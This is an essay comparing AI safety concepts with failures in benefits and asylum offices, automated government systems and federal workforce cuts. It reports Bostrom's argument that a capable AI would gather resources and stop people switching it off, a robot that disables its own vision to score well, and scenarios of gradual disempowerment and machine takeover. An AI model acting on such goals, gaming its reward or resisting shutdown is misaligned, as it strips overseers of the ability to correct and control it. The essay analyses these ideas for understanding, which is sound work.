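# Does thinking about superintelligence help us understand today's automated systems and bureaucracies?

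## The dispute and the ideas it depends on

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. For about two decades, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to work out how such a system might pursue the wrong goal and how people might lose control of it. Researchers in AI safety, the field that grew from this concern, now do much of their work on existing models. Some of them think their reasoning also explains failures that involve nothing superhuman, such as a government office that hits its targets while its decisions get worse. Many critics come from AI ethics, the field concerned with harms that AI systems now do to people, such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions. These critics reply that the reasoning leaves out most of what matters in such cases and diverts attention the cases need.

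The US Veterans Benefits Administration, which decides disability claims from former soldiers, told its regional staff in April 2013 to finish every claim more than two years old within 60 days, and to issue a provisional rating wherever evidence was still missing. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) audited the initiative. According to its *Review of VBA's Special Initiative To Process Rating Claims* (2014), the initiative was worse than the ordinary process at getting benefits to veterans quickly, and the agency removed every provisionally rated claim from its list of pending claims, even when the claim needed more work. When the initiative ended that June, the agency reported 1,258 claims older than two years, but the auditors found 7,823 unfinished ones that it had removed, according to FEDweek's *IG lambastes languishing VA claims process*. As the veterans'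 advocate Krause reported in *$40 Million In Improper Payments Due To Hickey's Provisional Rating Scheme*, the auditors also estimated that staff had misjudged 17,600 of 56,500 claims. Workers blamed the deadline for the problems.

Something similar happened in British asylum offices. A 2022 pilot in Leeds raised output from 1.3 to 2.7 decisions per caseworker per week, according to the Migration Observatory's *The UK's asylum backlog* (2026), and the Home Office extended the programme to all its asylum teams in 2023. Asian Lite's *Only half of asylum decisions meet its quality standards* (2024) reports that the share of sampled decisions passing the department's own quality checks fell from 72% in 2022/23 to 52% in 2023/24.

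To improve our understanding of these offices, the superintelligence literature has to add something to what people in other fields have long studied. V. F. Ridgway published a paper on the harmful effects of performance measures in 1956. According to a summary by Martin, an accounting professor, one of its cases is a public employment service that judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held. Ridgway's most quoted point, according to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, is that employees tend to treat a measure as a definition of what matters in the job, even when managers collect it purely for information. System safety, an engineering discipline older than AI safety, traces accidents to interactions among people, organisations and machines.

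### Wrong goals, from paperclips to cleaning robots

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the worry its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that even without malice, a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would pursue it at the expense of everything the goal leaves out. Instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same sub-goals, increases the danger. Money, computing power and continued operation help achieve almost any goal, so a paperclip maker and a theorem prover would both have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching them off.

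A story of this kind is a threat model, which explains how a harm would come about by naming who or what acts, the steps that lead to the harm, and what fails to stop it. One can write a threat model for the veterans' agency too. Leaders promise to clear the old claims and set a deadline. Staff rate files without the evidence, the files drop off the list, and the controls that should have tracked them don't work. The auditors wrote that without their audit, some veterans "may never have received final ratings decisions." This account shares a badly stated goal with Bostrom's, but it lacks most of what makes his machine frightening, because nobody outwits a supervisor or needs to gather resources or block a shutdown.

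Alignment is the problem of getting that goal right, so that a system pursues what its designers or users intend. Economists study a similar problem between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. The principal can seldom measure the real goal directly, so it relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The veterans' agency, for example, wanted prompt and correct decisions but counted old claims on a list. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

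Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, built a research programme around problems of this sort and set the superintelligent machine aside. Their subject was accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design of real AI systems. One need not invoke extreme scenarios to discuss these, they wrote, and doing so can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They did expect the problems to matter more as systems gained capability and autonomy. Their list has five entries, which they illustrate with a fictional robot that cleans offices:

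- Negative side effects are damage that the objective doesn't mention. The robot knocks over a vase because the direct path is faster.
- Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can disable its own vision.
- Scalable oversight is the supervision of work that is too costly or too hard to check. The robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to answer a question about every object.
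- Safe exploration means trying new actions without disastrous ones. The robot may experiment with mopping, though not with a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift means behaving well in conditions unlike those of training. Harsh chemicals that worked on a factory floor can ruin an office, and a learned system may be most confident where it is most wrong.

The same paper lists Goodhart's law as one source of reward hacking. A designer notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, rewards it for using bleach, and gets a robot that pours bleach down the drain. When a robot closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess, the cause is what the paper calls a partially observed goal, meaning that the reward depends on what the robot can see. The veterans' agency had both problems. Staff rushed the ratings, which is an example of Goodhart's law, and unfinished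 claims disappeared from the list, which is an example of a partially observed goal. The paper's terms help distinguish these two failures, which need different fixes but are both called "gaming".

The analogy is imperfect because the robot's designer wants to know about the mess, while an agency head who has promised to clear a backlog may prefer not to know. If so, the proxy serves the principal as much as the agent.

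Scalable oversight also closely resembles a problem in the asylum offices, where checking a decision properly means going through the case again. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI) inspected them again in 2025. According to its report, *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), none of the core decision-making units met the target that 75% of decisions reach the quality standard. For the year to October 2025, the inspectors calculated a figure of 54% and the Home Office had 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two. The department had also sent ministers a plan to rename its unsatisfactory decisions "correct decisions with errors".

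The same inspection shows how much the vocabulary can leave out. The inspectors blamed management's focus on output, and about 84% of the decision makers who answered their survey thought senior managers put quantity above quality. But the inspectors also blamed hurried recruitment with lower entry standards, compressed training, rigid limits on interview length and a lack of feedback. Over roughly a year, 882 decision makers left, an annual rate of 42%. Someone trying to fix the office would learn more from its recruitment records than from calling the departures a side effect of the output target, though that description is true.

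### From officials to software

Both agencies are bureaucracies, organisations that handle cases through written rules, divided tasks and a hierarchy of offices. People still decided the cases in both agencies, but in many other bureaucracies they no longer do. Bovens and Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described this change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), twelve years before Bostrom's book. They traced the history of the Dutch student grants office from the days when its officials knew the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. Those officials had so much freedom that they could award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department, after seeing a student arrive by car, decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

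The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Automating one step forced the office to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s an official did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer made the decision. From about 1996 applicants increasingly entered the data themselves. The case managers had gone, leaving system designers and managers, a help desk and the people who handled objections. Bovens and Zouridis call the original arrangement a street-level bureaucracy, the one with clerks at terminals a screen-level bureaucracy, and the one without case managers a system-level bureaucracy.

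An automated decision system is software that makes or shapes decisions about people, whether it follows fixed rules or uses a learned model. The Dutch examples followed fixed rules. A program that issues speeding fines from camera images doesn't try to maximise anything, so it has no reward to hack. Its typical fault is rigidity. A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing, but the law no longer allowed this under the automated scheme of 1990. If a wrong goal is being pursued, it must lie in the organisation that commissioned the program or in the law.

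Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion passed from case managers to the designers who turn statutes into decision trees and must settle what each vague term means. Designers of the student finance system built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected it. An alignment researcher would recognise the problem of losing part of an intention when turning it into formal instructions. Bovens and Zouridis, however, mostly ask who authorised the designers to interpret the law. They propose parliamentary review of the software, hardship clauses for people whom the rules don't fit, and publication of the decision trees. They also grant that automation removed a good deal of arbitrary power, and cite research in which legal quality rose when expert systems supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when the systems supported only part of the decision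 and officials relied on them too heavily.

### The blind spot

In the same year that the list of five problems appeared, Crawford and Calo (2016) made the opposing case in *Nature*. They argued that hospitals and courts already used autonomous systems without agreed methods for assessing their lasting effects on people, and called this a blind spot in AI research. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who thinks the trouble with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". Crawford and Calo identified three common responses to such worries. Companies comply with rules and best practice, often after a scandal; designers build users' values into products; and commentators conduct thought experiments, including one about a machine that comes to rule humanity. They considered all three valuable but insufficient, and proposed a "social-systems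 analysis" that follows a system's effects on everyone it touches, from conception to regulation, and includes asking whether anyone should build it.

One of Crawford and Calo's examples fits both camps. A machine-learning model predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well, except that it recommended sending patients with asthma home. Because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, the hospital always sent these patients to intensive care. They therefore rarely appeared in the records as people who had needed further care, and the model learned to treat them as low-risk. Amodei and colleagues would class this as a bad decision caused by poorly curated training data. Crawford and Calo would study the hospital guidelines and insurance policies behind the records. An engineer could use the safety category to recognize that the data may mislead,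 but would need to know about the intensive-care rule to explain how.

Crawford and Calo also argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from deployed systems. They gave examples of neglected harms but did not measure the distraction. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. They present it alongside a complaint from engineers that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into anything one can build. In their sketch, safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective for problems that ethics researchers attribute to a social system that reproduces old inequities.

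### Four claims

People who say that thinking about superintelligence offers useful insight into present systems may mean that it describes present failures well, predicts them, supplies remedies for them, or does not draw attention away from them. The first three claims depend on transfer, which means applying a threat model or remedy designed for one kind of system to another.

Description is the easiest to test. Researchers can take reports of real failures and check whether the safety vocabulary covers the actors, steps and missing safeguards that investigators found. Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe have tested the 2016 list in a similar way. The case for the vocabulary would be stronger if it drew distinctions that older vocabularies blur, as with the bleach and the camera. Repeatedly leaving out the main causes, as it leaves out recruitment in the asylum offices, would weaken that case,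 as would finding that Ridgway had already made the same points in 1956.

Predicting a failure is harder than recognising a proxy after an audit, which almost anyone can do. Someone would have to say beforehand which system will fail and how, and do better than people who know the office. Goodhart's law alone isn't enough to predict even the direction of the error. Indiana moved its welfare applications to call centres under a contract with IBM. According to *Caseworkers vs computers* (Eubanks, 2013), speed targets led staff to clear backlogs by ending benefits for "failure to cooperate", and a deaf woman lost food stamps and health cover because she couldn't complete a telephone interview. Eubanks is a critic of such systems, but *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023), a study of nearly 3 million recipients' records, estimates that food-stamp enrolment fell by 15%.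 By contrast, American disability judges, whose agency expects them to decide 500 to 700 cases a year, report that haste makes them more likely to approve claims, according to an article from NOSSCR, an association of claimants' representatives. To predict which way an office will err, one needs to know which answer is quicker to give and who pays for a mistake; in Indiana, the state paid for appeal hearings and IBM did not.

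Evidence that safety research can supply remedies would come from a trial in which one office adopts a method from that research, a similar office does not, and wrong decisions fall in the first. Amodei and colleagues suggest trip wires, which are weaknesses that designers plant to see whether the system exploits them. A benefits office could plant test claims with known answers. They also suggest keeping the system from learning how its reward arises, but this would work poorly with staff who can read the target in their own performance reviews. A third suggestion is to combine several rewards, since several are harder to game than one. The Home Office had a quality target beside its output targets, but the inspectors found that incentives and performance management promoted output. A failed trial would count against the claim, and so would a successful one if auditors already used the method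 under another name. Critics can also want remedies that no adjustment to a target would achieve. Eubanks, for example, wants to stop means-testing welfare.

The claim about attention depends on how readers, funders and legislators behave, and little on the quality of the ideas. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, asks whether worry about superintelligence diverts resources from established problems, justifies costly policies, or shuts some groups out of the debate. His doubts about the pace of AI now look mistaken, but his questions don't depend on them. He points to voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which covered only models more powerful than any then available. This suggests that attention may have been diverted, but we don't know whether the companies would otherwise have promised anything about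 their existing products. Evidence that talk of superintelligence had moved money, coverage or legislation from present harms to future ones would weaken the claim, while the claim would be stronger if work on present harms held steady or grew as such talk spread.

Any of these claims may hold while the other three fail. Goodhart's law might describe the veterans' agency perfectly after the audit, even if nobody could have used it to make a useful forecast in April 2013, it suggested no repair that the auditors had missed, and it took up time that legislators would have spent on veterans. A forecaster who assumes that every target gets gamed may be right most of the time without understanding how any office works. Planted test claims might reduce errors even if no safety researcher had described or foreseen the failure. And a literature that teaches nobody anything about benefits offices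 may still do those offices no harm if its readers would never have worked on benefits.

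## The argument that superintelligence thinking ignores institutions

Crawford and Calo supported their complaint about thought experiments with a few examples, and later critics have argued for it more fully. All of them conclude that people who reason from superintelligence misjudge institutions. Some argue from how offices handle information or how quickly organisations adopt technology, and others from the money behind talk of superintelligence or the movements it came from. A claim about money could be true without being evidence about whether the safety vocabulary fits a benefits office.

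### Offices as compression

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, make the most developed of these arguments. Henry Farrell is a political scientist and Cosma Shalizi a statistician. They build on Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI and the modern study of administration, who thought that large organisations exist because each person can attend to so little. Nobody can know a whole country, so a government works from census categories and a buyer works from prices. Farrell and Shalizi call such simplified pictures coarse-grainings. They count language models among them, because a model boils an enormous body of text down to patterns that people can put to use. Their argument runs roughly like this:

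1. Large organisations can coordinate millions of people only by compressing their circumstances into categories, counts and records.
2. Every compression throws information away, and the loss helps some people and hurts others.
3. AI systems compress too. They lose different details from those a form or a census loses, but they always lose some.
4. Officials at every level have to weigh goals that share no common measure, and they revise those goals as they go.
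5. Optimisation finds the best route to a goal that somebody has already stated, so it can't do this weighing.

They conclude that AI will change what offices overlook and whom they favour, but won't free them from politics. Anyone who pictures AI as a mind that can do anything will miss those changes.

Their example of lost information comes from the historian William Cronon. Grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that people could buy it without inspecting it. This helped honest traders, but the owners of grain elevators learned to mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to raise the whole batch to a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the grades looked like a technical matter. An alignment researcher would recognise this as reward hacking, since the owners met the grading rule and defeated its purpose.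 That diagnosis is correct, but it leaves out who set the grades, who was harmed by them, and why those people found it hard to object.

Some goals have no common measure. Simon and two colleagues described an American relief agency of the 1930s that had to choose between spending to revive the economy and spending to help the unemployed immediately. An asylum office could face the same difficulty. Suppose it can make 1,000 decisions a month, of which 600 are sound, or take more care and make 600, of which 480 are sound. If an unsound decision does *k* times as much harm as a sound one does good, the fast method is worth 600 − 400*k* and the careful one 480 − 120*k*. The fast method is better if *k* is below 3/7, or about 0.43, and the careful one is better if *k* is above that. A computer can do this sum instantly, but it can't calculate *k*, because *k* depends on how much refugees' safety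 matters compared with public money and the wait of everyone still in the queue.

Bostrom's followers could accept all of this, because a wrong *k* is a wrong goal, which is what they worry about. They disagree with Farrell and Shalizi about whether there is a right *k* to find, or only a balance that people have to keep renegotiating. The argument is weaker when it concludes from this that human officials are preferable. Officials have no formula for *k* either, and a language model could imitate the balance an office struck in its past decisions. Farrell and Shalizi answer that nobody has a general way to measure whether the model has balanced the goals well. That is true, but the asylum inspectors and the Home Office couldn't agree on how well the human caseworkers were doing either.

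Much of the essay's section on bureaucracy is also aimed at different people, those who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that at least matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to repair administration. Bullock, Hammond and Krier suggested in 2025 that one vast AGI system might complete all of a bureaucracy's tasks. Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, looked forward in March 2025 to millions of AI agents carrying out managers' orders in unison. Farrell and Shalizi reply that orders from the top are only a small part of how offices coordinate. Officials also adjust to one another and adapt rules to local circumstances their superiors don't know about. This is a good reply to Ball, but the fear of superintelligence doesn't depend on its being a good administrator. Bullock and his colleagues also warn that an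 AI-run state could become inscrutable and less free.

The essay challenges people who fear AI on the question of control. Chinese leaders have rewarded or sidelined provincial officials according to economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders turn to reports from a language model, Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to have their staff write documents that make the model's reports favorable to the officials. They hesitantly bet that bureaucracies with AI will be harder to control than either enthusiasts hope or critics fear. They also recall that exaggerated harvest statistics in Maoist China led the central authorities to take crops that people needed, and that more than 30 million starved. That catastrophe depended on false statistics and an obedient state, and it happened without an intelligent machine.

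### Which claims need language models to be weak

In May 2026 Farrell and Shalizi wrote that language models only loosely approximate human reasoning, that they become less coherent the longer they reason, and that greater scale won't readily fix this. They also argued that a model trained to do well on average must do worse in rare situations and with anything genuinely new. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of efficient computation, which the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both results were new and took long chains of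 reasoning, so the claims about incoherence and novelty no longer hold as general statements about language models.

Mathematics does have an advantage over administration, because a proof-checking program can separate valid proofs from invalid ones, so a model can fail many times without doing much harm. No comparable program can check whether a caseworker was right to believe an asylum seeker who gave inconsistent dates.

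The new results most weaken a contrast that Farrell and Shalizi take from Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein. In this contrast, a caseworker who meets an odd case uses it to work out what the policy means, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, perhaps with great confidence. This describes fixed programs and simple classifiers, but it fits much less well for a model that can read the file, the statute and the appeal judgments and reason about all three. The new results also weaken their point, from the political scientist Daniel Berliner, that software groups the common themes in public comments but misses the rare suggestion nobody had thought of. Researchers should test whether current models still miss such suggestions.

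Other parts of the argument don't depend on how good the model is. Someone would still have to choose *k*, and the model would still be limited to the information that reaches it. Farrell and Shalizi note that a state that represses dissent also destroys the evidence it would need to predict dissent. Junior officials would still have reason to slant the files. A better model would catch more of the slanting, but the officials would have good models too.

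### Expectations of AGI and the federal cuts

Farrell and Shalizi also argue that belief in AGI has already harmed government agencies. They write that speculation about AGI helped inspire the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team under Elon Musk that the Trump administration set up in January 2025 to cut federal spending and staff. If a bureaucracy exists to carry out its leader's programme, and AGI will soon do that better, a leader has little reason to keep expert staff. In the year after DOGE was set up, 386,826 workers left the federal government, about 17,000 of them through formal layoffs, according to Fortune (2026).

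Their most direct evidence is a conversation after the 2024 election, in which one of them asked somebody close to DOGE whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter because AGI would arrive in 2026. Farrell had already told what appears to be the same story in *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, so the two accounts amount to one source, who had no formal position in DOGE.

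Other reporting also connects DOGE to AI, but less specifically. *What's the point of DOGE?* (Feeney, 2025) reports that the journalist Ezra Klein asked many people involved in the administration what DOGE was for, and a surprising number said the government had to be stripped down and rebuilt before it could make good use of AI. An official who had been tracking the team told the Washington Post that it ultimately wanted to replace "the human workforce with machines" (Schneier on Security, *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans*, 2025). An early DOGE recruiter told former employees of the software company Palantir that AI agents could do the work of tens of thousands of federal staff, and some of them replied with clown emojis (Haskins and Elliott, *A DOGE Recruiter Is Staffing a Project to Deploy AI Agents*). Musk himself said that AI should replace some public-sector functions (Buntz,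 *Musk tests AI-powered government layoffs under Trump’s DOGE agenda*, 2025). But only Farrell's contact spoke of AGI, and people can want to automate paperwork without expecting a machine that matches humans at everything.

The pattern of the cuts doesn't fit the AGI explanation well. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, DOGE wanted as many cuts as possible as quickly as possible, and in February 2025 the government's personnel office told agencies to fire their probationary employees. Planners who expected AI to take over particular jobs would have chosen whom to fire by job, and would have been unlikely to start with park rangers, whom Feeney mentions among those fired. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the tax agency still planned to hire about 2,200 people to help process returns in 2026, although it had hired only 50 by the end of 2025. Julia Stoyanovich, who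 directs a centre for responsible AI at New York University, thought the aim was simply to shrink the government, according to NYU's *How DOGE used AI to reshape the government in just 100 days*. Farrell grants much of this. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a post on his newsletter Programmable Mutter, he calls AI speculation only one justification among several, and says he would be startled to learn that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had been reading the relevant manifestos.

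So the expectation of powerful AI probably made some people around the administration less worried about losing experts, but this evidence doesn't show that more experts would have kept their jobs without that expectation. Those people also welcomed a handover to AI, which the safety literature mostly treats as a danger.

### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a different reason to set superintelligence aside. They argue that a technology changes society when organisations adopt it, which happens much later than the invention of new methods or even of useful products. Adoption of electricity and other general-purpose technologies took decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. This would leave people and organisations in control and give them time to adapt. They therefore think that viewing AI as a humanlike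 intelligence is an inaccurate and unhelpful way to understand its effects on society. If AI turns out to be normal, they argue, the main dangers will be familiar ones such as inequality, so drastic policies that assume superintelligence will be hard to control would make matters much worse.

The Dutch student grants office took about thirty years to automate its work, which supports the part about adoption. The proofs of autumn 2026 don't refute that part, because they show how fast the methods improve rather than how fast offices adopt them.

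But slow adoption doesn't guarantee time to adapt, because leaders can act on what they expect a technology to do. An office can lose its experts in weeks and then wait years for the software meant to replace them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that the worst disruptions may come from people's anticipation of superhuman AI. The federal cuts would be a modest example if there were stronger evidence that expectations about AI motivated them.

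How fast AI spreads also has little bearing on which vocabulary best describes a failure. A program that issues speeding fines is normal technology, but the agency that commissioned it can still pursue a bad target. To show that the superintelligence literature is unhelpful here, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to compare its account of some failures with a better one. They don't attempt this, and they say that their essay states a worldview rather than defending a proposition.

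### Money and ancestry

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), O'Sullivan is more concerned with who benefits, and concludes that the prophecy of superintelligence is a strategy for power. He observes that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often building it. He argues that by putting a hypothetical catastrophe at the centre of debate, they make themselves look like indispensable guardians, which attracts investment and deflects regulation. Governments follow their lead, and the warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates gets overlooked.

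O'Sullivan's examples from government are mixed. He concedes that President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered civil rights and labour, though it kept its strictest duties for the largest models. He also concedes that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms. President Trump had revoked the Biden order almost a year before the essay appeared. We would need to measure whether attention has moved away from present harms. Even if it has, a company can profit from a correct warning, and O'Sullivan accepts that the abstract work clarified questions of control that later helped policymakers.

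He makes a better case for studying institutions with the OpenAI dispute of November 2023. The company's nonprofit board tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire them, and Altman returned. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The board had the formal power to remove him, but the staff and Microsoft prevailed. This episode should be at least as instructive as a proof about shutdown to a safety researcher who hopes someone will be able to halt a dangerous AI project.

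In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to a family of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that discriminatory attitudes have survived, and that talk of safety helps AI companies escape accountability. This history may explain whose interests the field neglects, but it can't show that a particular idea is false or useless. For example, the eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to detect discrimination.

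Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on ancestry, that engineers can test a system built for a specific task because they know the conditions it must handle, but can't do this for a system meant to do anything. The argument applies directly to offices. A department can use the law on student grants to test a program that calculates them, but it has no comparable standard for a general chatbot that staff consult about whatever comes up.

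*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which cites Gebru and Torres on accountability, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use people's preferences as a stand-in. The sample came from papers published from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential works on training language models, so it leans towards engineering and excludes later work. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) adds that researchers who do consider institutions tend to reduce them to relations between individuals, such as a principal and an agent. These findings suggest that much alignment research has a limited view of society, but not that safety research as a whole ignores institutions.

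### Gradual disempowerment

Some safety researchers have made institutions their main subject. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set aside the scenario of a sudden machine takeover and ask why governments, economies and cultures serve people as well as they do. Voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but the researchers think a larger part is that these systems have always needed people to function.

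A government needs taxes, most of which depend on people's work, so it has reason to educate its citizens and keep them productive. It needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders and who come from the population they would have to repress. It also needs officials, who interpret the rules and can bend them when they don't fit someone's case. If AI takes over much of this work, taxes on AI profits would replace taxes on wages, automated surveillance and weapons would replace many of the police and soldiers, and software would replace the officials. Leaders would have a motive for each change, because rival states would be doing the same, software costs less than staff, and there would be fewer people who could take bribes or object on grounds of conscience. Elections might continue, but the government would lose little by disregarding the public. Nobody has to plan this outcome, and each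 AI system may do just what its operator asked.

Other institutions may not correct the drift. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they become dependent on it at a time when it no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues find a partial precedent in countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The comparison is suggestive, though such countries differ from democracies in many other ways.

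In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) links present harms to catastrophe in another way. She distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from an "accumulative" one, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and lost trust weaken a society until a further shock brings it down. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that his worries differed from Gebru's, which he didn't think were existentially serious. On Kasirzadeh's account, Hinton and Gebru might be worried about different stages of the same process.

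Jedlička objects that both accounts include only the feedback that makes things worse. Kasirzadeh, Kulveit and their colleagues describe societies that slide towards disaster with hardly any organised opposition. But the offices in the previous section did meet opposition. Auditors exposed the veterans' agency, inspectors exposed the asylum teams, and a Dutch court overruled the software designers. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that such checks work only while people have some power to back them up, and they expect people to lose that power.

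Kulveit and colleagues disagree more fundamentally with Farrell and Shalizi about whether AI will make the state apparatus more obedient to whoever runs it. The mechanism depends on greater obedience, but Farrell and Shalizi expect the apparatus to be opaque, quarrelsome and open to manipulation from below. If Farrell and Shalizi are right, leaders will keep needing cooperative people for longer than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. Neither side dismisses institutions, and both would be alarmed by Ball's millions of obedient agents.

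Others have begun to combine the two literatures. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) draws on research into how politicians control bureaucracies, and points out that governments inherit procedures designed by predecessors with different aims. Rules that make decisions uniform also move judgement into designing the rules and handling exceptions, much as Bovens and Zouridis found in the Netherlands.

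### Looking for it in an office

Work on institutions helps us understand a present-day office only if it makes predictions about that office that could turn out to be wrong. Kasirzadeh's account does badly by this standard because she says that harms become critical when they pass certain thresholds but leaves others to set them. Any number of harms without a collapse is therefore consistent with her view.

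Kulveit and colleagues propose some measures, including the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in legal processes and policymaking, but they admit that for many systems we have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people. Counting the decisions that software makes would show that officials no longer made them, but not that the public had lost influence. The Dutch grants office is a difficult case for their argument because its officials had the discretion that supposedly ties the state to human interests, and they used it to give a girl less money because she could sew.

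The mechanism still implies some predictions. If states serve people partly because they need them, offices should already give worse service to groups whose work, taxes and votes matter least to the government. Asylum seekers are an obvious group to study, because they can't vote in British general elections unless they are citizens of certain countries. But anyone who thinks politicians neglect people without votes would predict the same without a theory of AI. A more distinctive prediction is that complaints and protests should change fewer decisions after an office replaces its caseworkers with software. Researchers could check this by comparing similar offices that automated in different years.

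Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to replace them, and so make the replacement more likely. They published this in January 2025, just as the federal cuts began. If this extends to governments, it would explain the attitude of Farrell's contact rather well, and the critics' best example of harm from AGI speculation would fit a mechanism from the safety literature. The idea also implies that hiring and training should fall first in the jobs that managers expect AI to do. Personnel records could test this, though the decision to fire people on probation, whatever their jobs, counts against it.

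Attempts to put numbers on the loss of human capacity are less convincing. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that an institution relying on AI loses 8% of its capacity a year, and cites older studies of outsourcing and skill loss in support. One of them reports a loss of 10 to 15% a month, which would compound to between 72 and 86% over a year. The 8% figure is therefore a guess about institutions, which makes the paper's estimates of how long we have before the damage becomes irreversible uncertain too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with chatbots for signs that people are losing touch with reality or with their own values, and connects this to gradual disempowerment. But it studies individual users, and an office with clear-headed staff could still treat claimants badly.

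*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes the most concrete claims, and criticises alignment research from within the study of AI risk. Großmann argues that people disagree too much, and change their minds too often, to supply a fixed target for alignment. He also argues that nobody can guarantee a complex system will meet such a target in every condition, and that well-behaved systems can still do harm together. He summarises the last point by saying that alignment does not compose. He partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions shape the effects of AI, but adds that institutions also change in response to AI and can create new risks.

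Großmann's example from policing shows how a harmless-looking program can go wrong. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, but one starts with slightly more recorded crime. The program sends a patrol to that district, where it records the crimes it sees, while crimes in the other district go unrecorded. The gap in the records is wider the next day, so the program sends the patrol back. The records can be accurate wherever the police go and still increasingly misrepresent crime across the city. A police department could test for this by sending some patrols to randomly chosen districts and comparing what they find with the program's predictions. Großmann takes the example from a 2018 study by Danielle Ensign and colleagues, who worked on the fairness of deployed systems, so research on present harms deserves the credit for this insight.

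He also warns that AI makes it easy to produce comments, applications and legal filings, which could swamp offices that relied on the effort of writing them to keep numbers down. If he is right, submissions should rise fastest where AI has cut the time needed to write one from hours to seconds, and waiting times should rise too unless the office also automates its own work.

Finally, Großmann insists that researchers define the target before they judge whether a system is aligned with it. Otherwise they can call any bad outcome misalignment after the fact. For the veterans' agency, that would have meant writing down in April 2013 what share of claims it should decide correctly, and how soon, before anyone knew what effect the deadline would have.

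## Are companies and bureaucracies like misaligned AI?

Some people think companies already are misaligned superintelligences, so nobody has to imagine one. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, describes three camps that draw different conclusions from this. One wants to control companies much more tightly or get rid of them. Another argues that because companies have made people far richer with fairly minor side effects, a misaligned superintelligence would be fine too. Since companies mostly stay under control, the third hopes to learn from them how to control AI.

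A similarity between two things is evidence only if the feature they share produces the outcome in question. A drug that damages a mouse's liver may damage a person's because the two livers work in much the same way, but mouse tests are misleading where the livers work differently. Companies and AI systems can both have goals that differ from ours, but to draw conclusions about one from the other, we also need to know what makes companies do harm, whether an AI system would share that cause, and whether some difference between them undermines the comparison.

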